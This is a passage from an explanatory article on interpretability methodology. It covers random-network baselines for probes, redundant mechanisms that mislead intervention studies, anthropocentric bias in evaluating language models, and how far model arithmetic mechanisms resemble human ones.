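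One of the paper's experiments used probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. The experiment then trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the real BERT did not do significantly better than those on the copies at any layer. Even a random network responds differently to different words, so a probe can learn that a review containing "awful" is probably negative.

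The comparison with random networks gives a simple significance test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

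Two other experiments supported part of the original finding. In one, BERT's middle layers did better than the random networks on parts of speech. The other used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token, before any layer changes them, already gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly and were clearly better than random ones by the end of the network. Pythia's layers do add some information about location, but much of it is already in the numbers the model looks up.

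If a probe does equally well on a trained model and a random network, the result doesn't distinguish what the model computes from what any network would preserve about its input. BERT may well still use the sentiment of a review, but researchers need a different experiment to test this.

Interventions can also mislead if a model has more than one way to produce an answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1, parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Someone who expects A to produce the output can set B to 0, see that the network still gives the right answers, and conclude that A is the mechanism. Someone who expects B to produce it can reach the opposite conclusion by setting A to 0. A better test is to set A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1 even though B is still 0, so B can't be the whole mechanism.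 Doing the same to B shows that A can't be the whole mechanism either.

Large networks often have backup mechanisms for the same behavior. A researcher with a human strategy in mind may find one mechanism that fits it and stop looking for the others.

These requirements would be too strict for early exploration, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts research that aims only to generate hypotheses. Someone scanning a model for directions that might be related to jealousy needs the random networks only if they go on to publish a direction as a finding.

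### Denying a model an ability because it isn't human

Researchers who are determined to avoid projection can make the opposite mistake. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two forms of it. The first, auxiliary oversight, is taking a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability when something else may have caused the failure.

Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by checking to which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that models often do better on the second test, because the first also requires the ability to answer questions about grammar. Language models had also seemed worse than people at sentences with nested clauses, in comparisons where only the people had received instructions and practice.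 When Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

Looking inside a model can reveal an ability that isn't apparent from its answers. Llama gives the wrong answer when asked what month is twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues took activations from month questions that Llama had answered incorrectly and inserted them into addition problems. In 63% of cases, Llama then gave the correct sum, such as 30 (10 + 20) for the October question. It could do the addition but not turn the result into a month.

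The second form is mechanistic chauvinism, treating any difference from the human method as proof that a model lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers should judge an ability by how general and flexible it is. In their addition example, a model that had memorised a list of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum outside the list, but a model with a method that works on new numbers can add, whether or not people use the same method.

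Claude's method does fairly well by this standard. The feature that combines a last digit of 6 with a last digit of 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, Claude had to predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared. Counting from 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

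The evidence for Llama is mixed. It uses the same 28 neurons for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours, so the mechanism is quite general. But when asked which month comes up to twelve months after another, it is right only 82% of the time, and most of its mistakes occur when the answer falls in the following year. Feucht and colleagues also found that it can't reliably do the same kind of arithmetic when asked for the remainder directly.

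Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers can use a human ability as an "initial search template", but that a model can count as having the ability without matching the human version. They are answering the objection that the human mind may be the only suitable standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. They add that researchers should revise their concepts as they learn how models work, and may end up with categories that don't apply to people at all.

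This is also a good defence of starting from cognitive science, but Millière and Rathkopf do not use it to excuse projecting human concepts onto models. They warn that researchers can decode a feature that contributes little to what a model does, as Darade and Thorat later found with the quotient.

### Does a human-like mechanism make a human-like mind?

Even if a mechanism passes all these checks and resembles a human one, it has been shown in only one model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (July 2026), a survey of research on how models handle grammar and meaning, concludes that models reuse some mechanisms across grammatical tasks, so they do more than memorise sequences of words. But these mechanisms are spread across many parts of a model, depend on how common a pattern is in the training text, and differ between models. The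 survey therefore treats the evidence as showing how particular models process language, not as proof that they have a human-like architecture.

For example, swapping the activation at a full stop changed many of DeepSeek's answers but almost none of Gemma's. Someone who had studied only DeepSeek might have concluded that language models wrap up sentences at the full stop, as readers do.

The survey recommends testing a supposed grammatical mechanism on different sentence structures and different words, including rare ones. A mechanism that works only for common words in one type of sentence is a poor candidate for a general rule. However, sensitivity to word frequency alone does not make a model different from people, who also read common words faster than rare ones.

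How human a mechanism looks also depends on how closely researchers examine it. Williams and colleagues argue that a network has no single correct division into parts, just as biologists can study an organ or its cells without either being more real. In broad terms, Llama answers "six months after August" the way many people do. It treats August as the eighth month, adds 6 to get 14, and counts the fourteenth month as February. A more detailed description shows that it adds 8 and 6 by working out several remainders at once, which hardly anyone does.
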